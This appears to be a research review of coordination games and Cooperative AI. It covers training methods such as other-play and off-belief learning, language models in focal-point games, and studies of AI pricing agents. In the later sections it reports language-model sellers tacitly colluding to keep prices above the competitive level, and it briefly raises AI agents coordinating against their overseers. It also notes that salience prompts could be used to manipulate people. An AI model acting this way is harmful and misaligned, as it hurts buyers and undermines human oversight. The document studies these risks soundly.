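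The first player would be worse off even if she alone saw the card, provided the second player knew she had. He would copy her guess, and each would get $2. Ignoring the card and guessing at random wouldn't help her, because he would copy that guess too. She is worse off because he reacts to what he thinks she knows, whether or not she uses it. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to comparing equilibria of two different games in this way. He shows that if the two situations are parts of one larger game, a player can't be worse off in equilibrium when she alone receives more information.

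Ignoring a message may not protect the listener either. In Chicken, you can disregard the other driver's announcement that he will go straight, but if he does, you must still swerve or crash. Conventions are even harder to ignore, because players are rewarded for doing what others do. In Schelling's game with five letters, a player who ignored her partner's proposal of R and chose at random would have a one in five chance of matching it.

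In a common-interest game you don't need to be able to ignore your partner, because he has no reason to mislead you. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one result is at least as good for every player as any other they could reach, it is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium they could have reached with less information is better for anyone. Such a result always exists when payoffs are identical. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) also makes the point that the best equilibrium then gives the players as high a payoff as the best outcome they could achieve by any means. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will reach this equilibrium, since players in a Hi-Lo game can have all the available information and still end up at Low.

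Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any set of possible payoffs in which no single result is best for everyone, they construct a game with those payoffs in which more information leaves some player worse off. So without a shared best result, the possible payoffs alone can't guarantee that more information is harmless.

### How rare pure common interest is

Few of the 144 two-player games in the catalogue that Dafoe and colleagues use are of this kind. Each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst without ties, in one of 24 ways, giving 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the two rows or the two columns only relabels a game, so each game appears four times, which leaves 144. The two players' rankings are identical in 24 of the 576 pairs, which makes 6 of the 144 games, or about 4%. The rankings are exactly opposite in another 6 games, and the remaining 132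 are mixed-motive.

This isn't an estimate of how often people meet such games, because people don't face problems at random. They choose partners who share their aims, and they build teams and firms partly to align their interests. The catalogue also leaves out games with ties, including the drivers' game. But even identical rankings don't guarantee agreement about risks, as the two colleagues found. Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world but don't estimate how common pure common interest is.

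Their main example of pure common interest is a person and an AI system that developers have successfully aligned with her. They call this pair "an edge case in the space of cooperation problems". If the alignment is complete, neither has aims it could advance by exploiting the other's coordination skill. If it is incomplete, her partner has hidden aims.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish this vertical relationship, between a person and her own system, from the horizontal one between parties with separate interests, which they see as central to Cooperative AI. For example, two companies might each train a system to negotiate for them. Even if each system is perfectly aligned with its owner, the owners may want different deals. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue that many real problems are like this, with several good agreements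 that favour different sides. They find that an agent can prevent some failures by adapting to its partner's idea of a fair agreement, but that such an agent faces a trade-off between cooperating reliably and being hard to exploit.

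## How AI systems acquire the skill, and what they learn with it

An agent has to learn how partners behave before it can adapt to them. The main worry is that if an agent can predict people's choices well enough to match them, it may also be able to manipulate them. How serious this worry is depends on how the agent acquired its skill.

### Private conventions

Developers usually train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing a huge number of games with copies of itself. This works well for chess, where a strong strategy is strong against anyone. In a cooperative game, the copies can settle on any convention, since every copy shares it. Researchers test whether an agent can work with anyone else by using cross-play, which pairs it with a partner that learned the same game in a separate training run.

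The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which you can see your partner's cards but not your own. You and your partner try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, scoring a point for each card, up to 25. You can use one of eight tokens to point out which of your partner's cards are green, for example, or which are 3s. Three wrong plays end the game. Since hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. If you and your partner point out a colour only when the card is ready to play, then "green" also means "play this now".

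*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that a leading self-play agent scored 23.97 with the partner it trained with and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, an agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Each was following a convention that had worked well in training.

### Other-play

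Hu and colleagues wanted a training method that would let agents from different developers coordinate the first time they meet, a problem they named zero-shot coordination. They explained their solution with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten unlabelled levers and both score 1 if they pull the same lever. The strangers can do no better than choose at random, which scores 0.1 on average.

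Now suppose one of the levers gives a reward of only 0.9. Self-play agents ignore it, because two copies that train together can agree on one of the nine levers that give 1. But the lever they settle on varies between training runs, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11.

Other-play changes what happens in training. Before each round, the training program shuffles any options that the rules treat alike, and it does so separately for each player. Here, it shuffles the nine levers that pay 1. An agent that always pulls the third lever now has a partner whose third lever could be any of the nine. The 0.9 lever stays where it is, because no other lever is equivalent to it. If the agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p, the pair's average payoff is

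0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This is 0.11 when p is 0, 0.9 when p is 1, and below 0.9 for every value in between. The best strategy is therefore to always pull the 0.9 lever, and in the experiment agents from separate runs all did so. A team reasoner picks the 9 over the two 10s for the same reason. Hu and colleagues also proved that if your partner's developer uses other-play, yours can do no better than to use it too.

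In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so the program shuffles them, which raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a second training task, in which the agent predicts which cards are playable, raised it to 22.07. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only three.

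Other-play removes only conventions that depend on telling equivalent options apart. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and that convention works the same however the program shuffles the colours. The method also needs someone to list the game's symmetries in advance.

Developers who agreed to use other-play would still write their own training programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by building 22 versions of the program. They discarded the 11 whose agents played badly even with their own training partners. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents from different versions scored 4.85 together on average, against 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same version. The result covers one game and one method, but it suggests that developers need to agree only on the general procedure.

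### Off-belief learning

In *Off-Belief Learning*, published a year after other-play, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tried to stop private conventions from forming at all. In their main example, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light without penalty, or remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers the payoff by 5. She can also end the game for a payoff of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a payoff of 0.5.

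Alice and Bob earn 10 if they have agreed on what the light means. If they are strangers, and Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability c, they earn 20c − 10 on average when he guesses. Removing the barrier guarantees them 5, so the light is the better choice only if c is above 3/4. Self-play agents used the light anyway, and in cross-play they gained 10 about half the time and lost 10 the rest of the time.

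An agent trained by off-belief learning interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, but expects the partner to play well from then on. A light turned on at random would tell Bob nothing, so he ignores it. Alice expects this, so she removes the barrier. Hu and colleagues proved that the method always leads to the same strategy, so separate developers who used it would get compatible agents.

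They could then repeat the process with this strategy in place of random play. A second-level agent assumes that its partner's past hints came from a first-level player, who tends to point out useful cards, and so infers more from them. In Hanabi, first-level agents scored 20.85 in cross-play, while fourth-level agents scored 23.76, close to their self-play score of 24.10.

Off-belief learning doesn't solve the drivers' problem. When two players choose once and at the same time, neither has any past action to interpret, so the method becomes the same as self-play and can settle on either side of the road. Hu and colleagues suggest training the agents as if one player moved first. But if the second driver assumes that the first chose at random, he still has no reason to prefer left or right.

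### Training with varied partners and with data about people

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners so that it can't rely on any one convention. In an early version called fictitious co-play, the partners are self-play agents from many separate runs, including copies saved before they finished learning.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. Since testing with people is slow and expensive, they trained agents to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player games from a Hanabi website, and used these agents as stand-ins for people. They gave other researchers a sample of 1,858 of those games. The best method that used the sample trained an agent to do as well as possible alongside a partner that imitates people.

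| Training method | Human games available | Average score with the stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 |
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | None | 21.04 |
| Training with an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Training with an imitation of people | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| The stand-ins themselves | 101,096 | 22.76 |

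Off-belief learning did best among the methods that used no human games, and it also beat the methods that used the small sample of human games. Methods that used human games beat it only when they had the full collection. The stand-ins for human players imitate a community that follows a published system of conventions, so results with casual players might differ.

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much people rely on more than the literal meaning of hints. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only what the hints literally revealed and the cards in view. Pairs of people from the same website failed 26 percentage points less often than this predicted. On the same turns, the card that looked safest on literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards people played failed 5.3% of the time.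 Fukushima and colleagues note that the gap doesn't prove a shared convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap.

They also analysed older games between people and three AI partners. One partner, Outer, gives informative hints without reasoning about what the person will do with them. The other two choose each hint to prompt a particular action. People's plays failed 34.4% of the time with Outer and 14.4% of the time with the better of the other two.

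The most recent tests with people use Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. In tests with 73 human partners in kitchens it had never seen, the agent scored higher than agents from five earlier methods. The participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

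Part of the training made the agent predict the state of the game a moment later. This depends on the partner's next move, so the agent had to learn to predict its partner. Without this prediction task, its cross-play scores fell. Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent's internal state came to represent how skilled its partner was. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports that, in a test with 119 people, an agent that adapts to its partner's strategy scored higher than two strong alternatives.

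### Language models

Language models learn from what people write, which gives them a source of common knowledge that these agents lack. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 language models play Hanabi. The best averaged about 15 points, while expert human players score above 20. When the researchers paired different models, the score was between the scores each model got with copies of itself. There was no collapse like the one from 23.97 to 2.52, probably because the models all learned from much the same text.

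AI systems still invent conventions that their partners don't share. When Hayler and colleagues had pairs of different models play the cat-and-dog game, the pairs scored well below the 5 points they could have got by removing the barrier. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each justified its choice as the natural one. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time when it knew nothing about its partner. When told that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the barrier about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave the partner no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, reliably removed the barrier when they weren't told that their partner was a copy. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2.

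Labels help only if both players give them the same weight. In a version of the lever game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest and another had a big red arrow beside it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff, and other models switched between the two.

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues proposed that all developers give their models a short set of written principles. The main principle is to avoid any action that depends on a convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one. The principles reduced failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. They also made the models too cautious in games that called for building a convention over several rounds, where the models kept choosing the safe option.

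These games have a safe option or a uniquely good one. Aharon and colleagues tested how language models handle options that differ only in their labels. They gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions in each city. In the three versions, players picked an option, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same option as the partner. Aharon and colleagues scored the answers by multiplying the matching rate by the number of options, so choosing at random scores about 1 and perfect matching on five options scores 5. They also ran GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but based their main analysis on seven open models whose full reasoning they could read.

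When the players tried to match, the seven models together did about as well as people in Amsterdam and clearly worse in Nottingham. Models from a single family did better:

| Players trying to match | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Llama models with a prompt about culture | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| Qwen models | 1.92 | 2.14 |
| Qwen models with a prompt about culture | 2.80 | 2.31 |

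The models often missed the answers that most people chose. People in Nottingham who were asked to choose among five times of the week overwhelmingly said Saturday night, while most models split between two answers. When people had to guess which of 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 a partner would choose, most picked 2000, but many models picked 1979, the only prime number.

The prompt about culture told a model that it was from Nottingham or Amsterdam, that its partner was a person from the same city, and that it should choose accordingly. On the question about times of the week, the models' score rose to 4.74 because nearly all of them now chose Saturday night. It isn't clear which part of the prompt helped, because it also changed the partner from another language model, as in the basic prompt, to a person.

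Models also match one another more easily than they match people. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people tended to choose Florida. When a prompt recommended the option least like the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. The models scored 2.86, close to people's 2.88, but a model that chooses Ontario doesn't match a person who chooses Florida.

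Aharon and colleagues mixed the answers of 50 people with 50 from the model GPT-oss-120B. On the matching questions, the mixed group scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. With the prompt about culture, the gaps shrank to 0.09 and 0.49. The model was then a better partner for people, though still not as good as another person from the same city.

The models' written reasoning suggests why thinking for longer didn't help them match. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on a list that Aharon and colleagues had shuffled. With the prompt about culture and a high reasoning setting, it often picked 1978 over 2000 because Nottingham Forest, a local football club, won the league that year. The fact was correct, but people in Nottingham more often thought of 2000, the round number.

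### Whether the skill can advance on its own

Some of these methods use very little information about the partner. Other-play needs only a list of the game's interchangeable parts, and Hayler and colleagues' principles fit in a short paragraph. An agent that learns from these methods gets better at noticing when it and its partner have no agreement to rely on, which seems unlikely to help it manipulate anyone.

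Such methods also produce large gains. In Dizdarević and colleagues' comparison, self-play scored 10.16 and the stand-ins scored 22.76 with one another. Off-belief learning covered 86% of that difference without any data about people. Part of its success comes from interpreting the partner's hints, since higher levels read more into them. But it treats the partner as a generic sensible player and learns nothing about what any particular person notices or wants.

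However, none of these methods teaches an agent to use focal points that depend on labels. If all ten levers give the same reward, other-play agents average 0.1, however the levers are labelled. People do far better when labels differ, as Schelling's respondents did with heads and tails. Hu and colleagues left such labels out because they wanted methods that work between agents with no shared background. To use labels to coordinate with people, an agent has to know what stands out to them.

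Someone who wants to influence people can use the same knowledge. A shop that knows which spot customers will notice first can put its most profitable product there. Aharon and colleagues warn that prompts like theirs, which fit a model's sense of salience to a chosen population, could also be used to manipulate people or make their choices more alike. Hanabi agents that choose hints by predicting how a person will respond already influence that person, although both players benefit. Zhang and colleagues' agent recognises unskilled partners, and an agent that can do this could give them more help or take advantage of them.

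But further work on coordination may add little to this danger. The prompt about culture involved no training, so the models already knew that people in Nottingham would think of Saturday night. If language models learn such things from ordinary text, manipulators can use that knowledge whether or not anyone works on coordination. Persuasion also requires skills that matching doesn't, such as finding arguments that change someone's mind. However, research on prompting could make the knowledge easier to use for any purpose.

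Training in coordination can improve other abilities, at least in a small language model. After Ramesh and colleagues trained one on Hanabi, its score rose by 11 percentage points on a cooperative guessing game and by 6.4 on a test of reasoning about time. They did not test manipulation, but researchers could use the same design to measure how well a model can mislead people before and after it learns to match their choices.

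## How coordinated pairs can harm outsiders

Two agents that match each other perfectly and never mislead each other can still harm a third person. The proof that no partner can exploit coordination skill compares only the two players' payoffs.

Suppose two dealers each want to buy a painting. Two equally good paintings go on sale at the same time in different rooms, and each dealer must pick a room without knowing the other's choice. Each dealer would pay up to $1,000, and the owner will accept $200 for either painting. If the dealers go to different rooms, each pays $200 and gains $800. If they go to the same room, they bid the price up to $1,000, so neither gains anything and the other painting doesn't sell.

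Dealers who choose at random pick the same room half the time, and each gains $400 on average. If both think of the same rule, such as "whoever comes first in the alphabet takes the first room", each gains $800 every time. Their payoffs are always identical, so neither can exploit the other, but the owner loses. She ends up with $1,000 and a painting worth $200 to her when they pick the same room, and with $400 when they don't, so the dealers' skill cuts her average from $800 to $400. The dealers together gain more than she loses, because both paintings now go to people who value them more than she does.

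Dafoe and colleagues give examples of harm to outsiders, including criminals who use reputation systems to find reliable partners and countries whose growing unity endangers their rivals. They also mention rent seeking, in which people work together to take wealth from the rest of society without producing more.

### Two sellers and their buyers

Economists have studied this kind of harm most closely in markets. Suppose two shops sell the same product to 100 buyers, who each want one. The product costs a shop $1. Buyers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop can charge $4 or $3, and the table shows their profits in dollars:

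| | Charge $4 | Charge $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $4 | 150, 150 | 0, 200 |
| Charge $3 | 200, 0 | 100, 100 |

Buyers pay $400 in total if both shops charge $4, and $300 otherwise. When both charge $4, each shop earns $50 more than when both charge the lower price, and buyers pay the extra $100.

The buyers lose more than the shops gain if some of them stop buying. Suppose ten of them value the product at only $3.50. If both shops charge $4, they sell 90 units and earn $135 each, which raises their combined profit by $70. The 90 remaining buyers pay $90 more in total, and the other ten each lose the 50 cents they would have gained by buying at the lower price, so the buyers lose $95 altogether.

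This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so if the shops compete only once, skill at matching won't keep prices up. But suppose they compete every day, and each charges $4 until the other undercuts it and $3 from then on. A shop that undercuts gains $50 on the first day and loses $50 on every later day. Undercutting doesn't pay if, each day, the chance that the competition will continue to the next is more than 50%. Keeping prices high in this way, without any agreement, is called tacit collusion.

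The threat of punishment, not a focal point, stops the shops from undercutting each other, but they still have to settle on a price. Suppose they can charge any amount up to $10, the most that buyers will pay, and can punish by selling at cost. A shop that undercuts by a cent nearly doubles its profit for a day and then earns nothing, whether the price was $3 or $9. The same threat can therefore sustain any price in the range. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) call the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory" in *How language model agents reshape price competition*.

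If both shops knew that buyers would pay exactly $10, that would be the obvious price. Real sellers seldom know this, and sellers with different costs may prefer different prices. If one tries $7 while the other tries $8, the first takes all the buyers, and the second can't tell whether its rival is undercutting it or has misunderstood. A focal point can solve this coordination problem.

### Focal prices

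A legal limit on prices can be a focal point. In the 1980s most American credit card issuers faced a state limit on the interest they could charge. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, tested whether the limits helped lenders to collude. Some lenders might charge the maximum because their costs are so high that they would charge more if they could. The researchers used a statistical model to separate these lenders from those that could have charged less. In their working paper, they report that well over half of issuers charged the maximum, and that a significant share did so although the limit wasn't keeping their rates down. They concluded that tacit collusion was common early in the decade but became harder to sustain as state markets merged into a national one.

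In *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly*, Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan (2024) estimate who pays when credit card lenders don't compete, though they call the evidence of collusion on card rates suggestive. In their model, 20 lenders that compete over credit limits but still collude on interest rates replace a single lender. The change is worth a one-time payment of $3,600 to the poorest tenth of earners, about half their annual income, and $1,200 to the richest tenth. Full competition would have been worth nearly $5,000 to the poorest tenth, so collusion on rates and the small number of lenders cost them roughly $1,400.

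Laboratory experiments, however, have not found that price ceilings help sellers collude. After earlier experiments found no such effect, *Collusion through price ceilings* (2011) describes markets designed to make a ceiling as likely as possible to work as a focal point. Sellers with a ceiling still colluded no more often than sellers without one, and prices stayed close to the competitive level. This may be because a ceiling suggests a price to sellers but doesn't stop them from undercutting it. The result may also mean that Knittel and Stango's lenders charged the same rate for some other reason.

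Petrol stations provide clearer evidence. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) studied 15 years of prices in Perth, Australia, where each station's price jumped and then fell a little every day until the next jump. Until April 2009 the jumps came on various days of the week. After that nearly all came on Thursdays, and from March 2010 the daily cuts settled at two cents a litre. The average margin rose from 4.85 to 10.01 cents a litre. Part of the rise reflects a national trend, but comparisons with other Australian cities suggest that 1 to 3.5 cents of it was specific to Perth.

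BP, the largest chain, led the change over three years by moving its own prices first and seeing who followed. It set a convention this way without communicating except through prices. A government programme meant to help drivers find cheap petrol made this easier. The state required every station to submit its next day's price by 2 pm and published the prices online, so each chain could see exactly what the others charged.

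Even the last digit of a price may help sellers coordinate. Lewis (2015), in *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations*, found that American petrol prices were higher, and changed less often, in places where more stations used prices ending in odd digits, particularly 5 and 9. The pattern remained after Lewis controlled for other features of each market, but this correlation can't show that the endings caused the higher prices.

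### Sellers that are AI systems

Firms increasingly let software set their prices. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to collude and they couldn't communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own for several rounds before prices recovered. Economists doubted that firms would use these programs, because they needed long training and a competitor could easily have exploited them.

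*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also gives evidence from a real market in a case study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose by 28%, but only after both had adopted the software. This pattern fits collusion better than the software just being good at pricing.

Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw recent prices and its own profits, and kept notes from one round to the next. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or hint that its rival was an AI system. The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. One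 version included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The other only repeated the importance of profit, and under it the two firms together earned close to what a single monopolist would.

To find out why the sellers didn't undercut, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set higher prices than before, so the sellers seem to have held back partly to avoid a price war. The main results also held with the more recent GPT-5.2.

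In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets with four sellers, where collusion is harder. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and cut each rival's profit to 0.08. Lee used the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Groups of four Claude sellers earned 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, Gemini sellers 72%, and DeepSeek sellers 24%.

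GPT sellers earned none of the extra profit, but they weren't competing. Their prices never settled and drifted above the monopoly level, so high that too many customers stopped buying. They seem to have avoided undercutting each other but failed to agree on a price. If they had coordinated better, their customers might have paid less, though still more than in a competitive market.

Lee also tested markets that mixed the models. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling. Markets with one seller of each kind were less collusive than the average single-model market, but mixed markets in general were not. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), differences between the sellers also lowered prices but did not remove the whole increase.

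Gemini sellers opened with the highest prices and kept them highest. They earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers beside them, which charged a few cents less. After prices had settled, a Gemini seller responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. Schelling's parachutist benefits from announcing where he will be, because his partner then has to walk to him. Here, the Gemini sellers did the most to set the pricing convention, but this put them at a disadvantage.

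Whether sellers collude also depends on what they can see. Bichler and colleagues studied two sellers of identical products, where every buyer goes to the cheaper one. With older learning algorithms, prices ended up close to cost in 25 of 28 pairings. Language models that saw the rival's full price record and set a new price every round kept prices high. When the models saw only a summary of their own profits and could revise their pricing only every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. Keeping to a convention is hard for sellers who can't see whether the other side is following it. Someone who wants to prevent collusion might therefore do better to restrict what sellers can see than to make them worse at coordinating.

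### Agents that share a goal

In their survey of multi-agent risks, Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others, and they expect AI collusion to differ from human collusion. It may make little sense to ask whether a simple pricing program intended to collude, and existing law may not cover its behavior. The distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they don't, may also not hold for systems that communicate in unfamiliar ways.

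They add that colluding firms are normally rivals who have overcome the urge to compete, whereas AI agents may share a goal from the start, possibly one that people don't want them to pursue. Such agents would be playing a common-interest game, in which none would be tempted to undercut the others and the only problem would be coordination. AI agents might also coordinate against the people who oversee them.

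According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion. The dealers in the two rooms use the same skill as a couple looking for each other in a department store, but the dealers' success harms someone else. A developer who trains an agent to match its partners therefore can't expect it to be good only at harmless matching.

### When an opponent can predict you

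A shared sense of what stands out can also be dangerous to the people who have it. In the 1990s Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller ran experiments in which one player hid a prize in one of four boxes, marked A, B, A and A, and another player opened one box to look for it. A hider who chooses at random can hold the seeker to a 25% chance of success. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, analysed what players actually did:

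| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

On these figures, seekers would find the prize 32% of the time. A seeker who knew the hiders' habits could win 40% of the time by always opening the third box. Other versions used different labels, or replaced the prize with a mine that the seeker wanted to avoid. In all six versions, the player who gained from matching did better than if both had chosen at random.

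The B stands out because of its letter, and the boxes at the ends because of their position. Hiders who avoided these boxes crowded into the third, the only one with nothing special about it. Crawford and Iriberri explain this with level-k reasoning. Imagined naive players favour the obvious boxes, a level-1 hider avoids them by choosing the third, and a level-2 seeker expects this and looks there. Other economists dispute the explanation because the same assumptions about naive players don't account for how people choose among such boxes when both players want to match.

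Whatever the explanation, the hiders lost because their thinking was predictable. The same thing can happen to a teacher placing the right answer in a multiple-choice test, if students who don't know the answer can guess where teachers tend to put it. An agent that always chose the most salient option would do much worse than these hiders, since a seeker who knew its habit would win every time. But a hider who understands which option stands out doesn't have to choose it, and can pick a box by tossing a coin twice instead.

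Choosing at random works less well for two people who have to find each other while avoiding someone else. Suppose two friends want to meet in one of four cafés, and a man they both dislike is trying to find them. If one café is the obvious choice for all three, the friends will meet, but he will be there too. If all three choose at random, the friends meet without him only 3 times in 16. If the friends have a private convention that he can't guess, they always meet, and he finds them only a quarter of the time.

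Off-belief learning is designed to prevent private conventions, and everyone who runs it gets the same strategy. An opponent could therefore run it and know what the agent will do.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the harm

Dafoe and colleagues give two theoretical arguments and one historical argument for their hypothesis that large, widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to do more good than harm.

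They note that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. When many people become better at cooperating, the direct benefits will often exceed that harm. This is plausible for coordination skill, since people constantly use it to drive, talk and meet, usually without harming anyone. But the benefits may not exceed the harm in a particular case. The dealers gained more than the owner of the paintings lost, while the two shops gained less than their buyers lost once some buyers had dropped out.

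Spreading the skill widely may not protect the buyers either, because small groups coordinate more easily than large ones. In Schelling's experiment, 86% of people said heads. If each member of a group has that chance of making the obvious choice, two people will both make it 73% of the time, while 100 people will almost never all make it. A modest improvement would therefore help two sellers but do little for 100 buyers trying to organise a boycott. If the chance rose to 99%, two people would succeed 98% of the time and 100 people 37% of the time, so a very large improvement would help the buyers too, though each would still be tempted to break the boycott.

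Dafoe and colleagues also argue that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, much as they do when two chess players both train. Cooperative gains, by contrast, add up, and people benefit from helping others cooperate better. In hide-and-seek, the gains do cancel, because a seeker's advantage disappears once hiders learn to choose at random. But in collusion, a seller that is good at finding a common price does better when its rival is good at it too, so the sellers' gains add up at the buyers' expense.

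Dafoe and colleagues argue that larger cooperative groups have tended to outdo smaller, parasitic ones. In biology, single cells gave way to many-celled organisms, and in human history, tribes gave way to cities and states. Shared conventions such as languages presumably helped, so this is some evidence in favour of coordination skill. But the success of large groups shows that they were effective, and the people they conquered may not have benefited. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think competition between groups probably drove these changes.

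Large societies have also had to forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as price-fixing. Lee notes that competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, but sellers who reach a high price just by watching one another may never have agreed to anything.

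## When a convention gives one side more

The two dealers could never exploit each other, because going to different rooms was worth $800 to each of them. Suppose one painting is better than the other and always hangs in the first room. The rule that the dealer whose name comes first in the alphabet takes the first room still keeps them apart, but it gives the same dealer the better painting every time. An unequal convention like this one gives one side a larger share of the gains than an available alternative would. The other dealer can follow the rule just as skilfully, but whether that skill benefits him depends on what would happen without it.

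### When both sides still gain

Ann and Ben each have to pick one of two concerts without talking. They want to go together, but Ann prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky. If they go to different concerts, neither enjoys the evening. This is Battle of the Sexes, which Stastny and colleagues present under the name Bach or Stravinsky with these payoffs (Ann's come first):

| | Ben: Bach | Ben: Stravinsky |
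|---|---|---|
| Ann: Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Meeting at either concert is a Nash equilibrium. There is also a third, mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. If Ben goes to Bach with probability q, Ann gets 3q on average by going to Bach and 2(1 − q) by going to Stravinsky. She is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, so q must be 2/5. By the same reasoning, Ann goes to Stravinsky with probability 2/5, so each goes to their favourite concert 60% of the time.

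The two players meet at Bach with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 0.24 and at Stravinsky with the same probability, so they match 48% of the time. Each earns 3 × 0.24 + 2 × 0.24 = 1.2 on average.

Now suppose they both follow a convention of choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet. They always meet at Bach, where Ann gets 3 and Ben gets 2. Ben would prefer the opposite convention, but he still gets 0.8 more than he would with no convention.

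The same is true whatever the shares are. Call the larger share L and the smaller share S, as Isoni and colleagues do, and let a mismatch pay nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to the other's favourite with probability S/(L + S). A player who always chose her own favourite would get L whenever the other player came along, so each earns

L × S/(L + S) = LS/(L + S).

In the mixed equilibrium, the disfavoured side's expected payoff is S multiplied by L/(L + S). That fraction is less than 1, so this side always does better under the convention, which gives it S.

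Both players gain from the convention, but the disfavoured player may gain very little. The convention raises the disfavoured player's payoff by S²/(L + S) and the favoured player's by L²/(L + S). With shares of L = 3 and S = 2, the favoured player gains a little over twice as much as the other. With shares of 10 and 1, the favoured player gains 100 times as much, and the disfavoured player gains only 0.09.

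### When the side that yields loses

Two drivers meet where a road narrows. If both pull over a little, they can squeeze past each other, which is worth 1 to each. If only one pulls over, she gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither does, they get stuck and both get nothing. This is a game of Chicken:

| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Go | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver yields with probability q, the expected payoff is q + 0.5(1 − q) for yielding and 1.5q for going. These are equal when q is 1/2, so in the mixed equilibrium the four outcomes are equally likely and each driver's expected payoff is (1 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0)/4 = 0.75.

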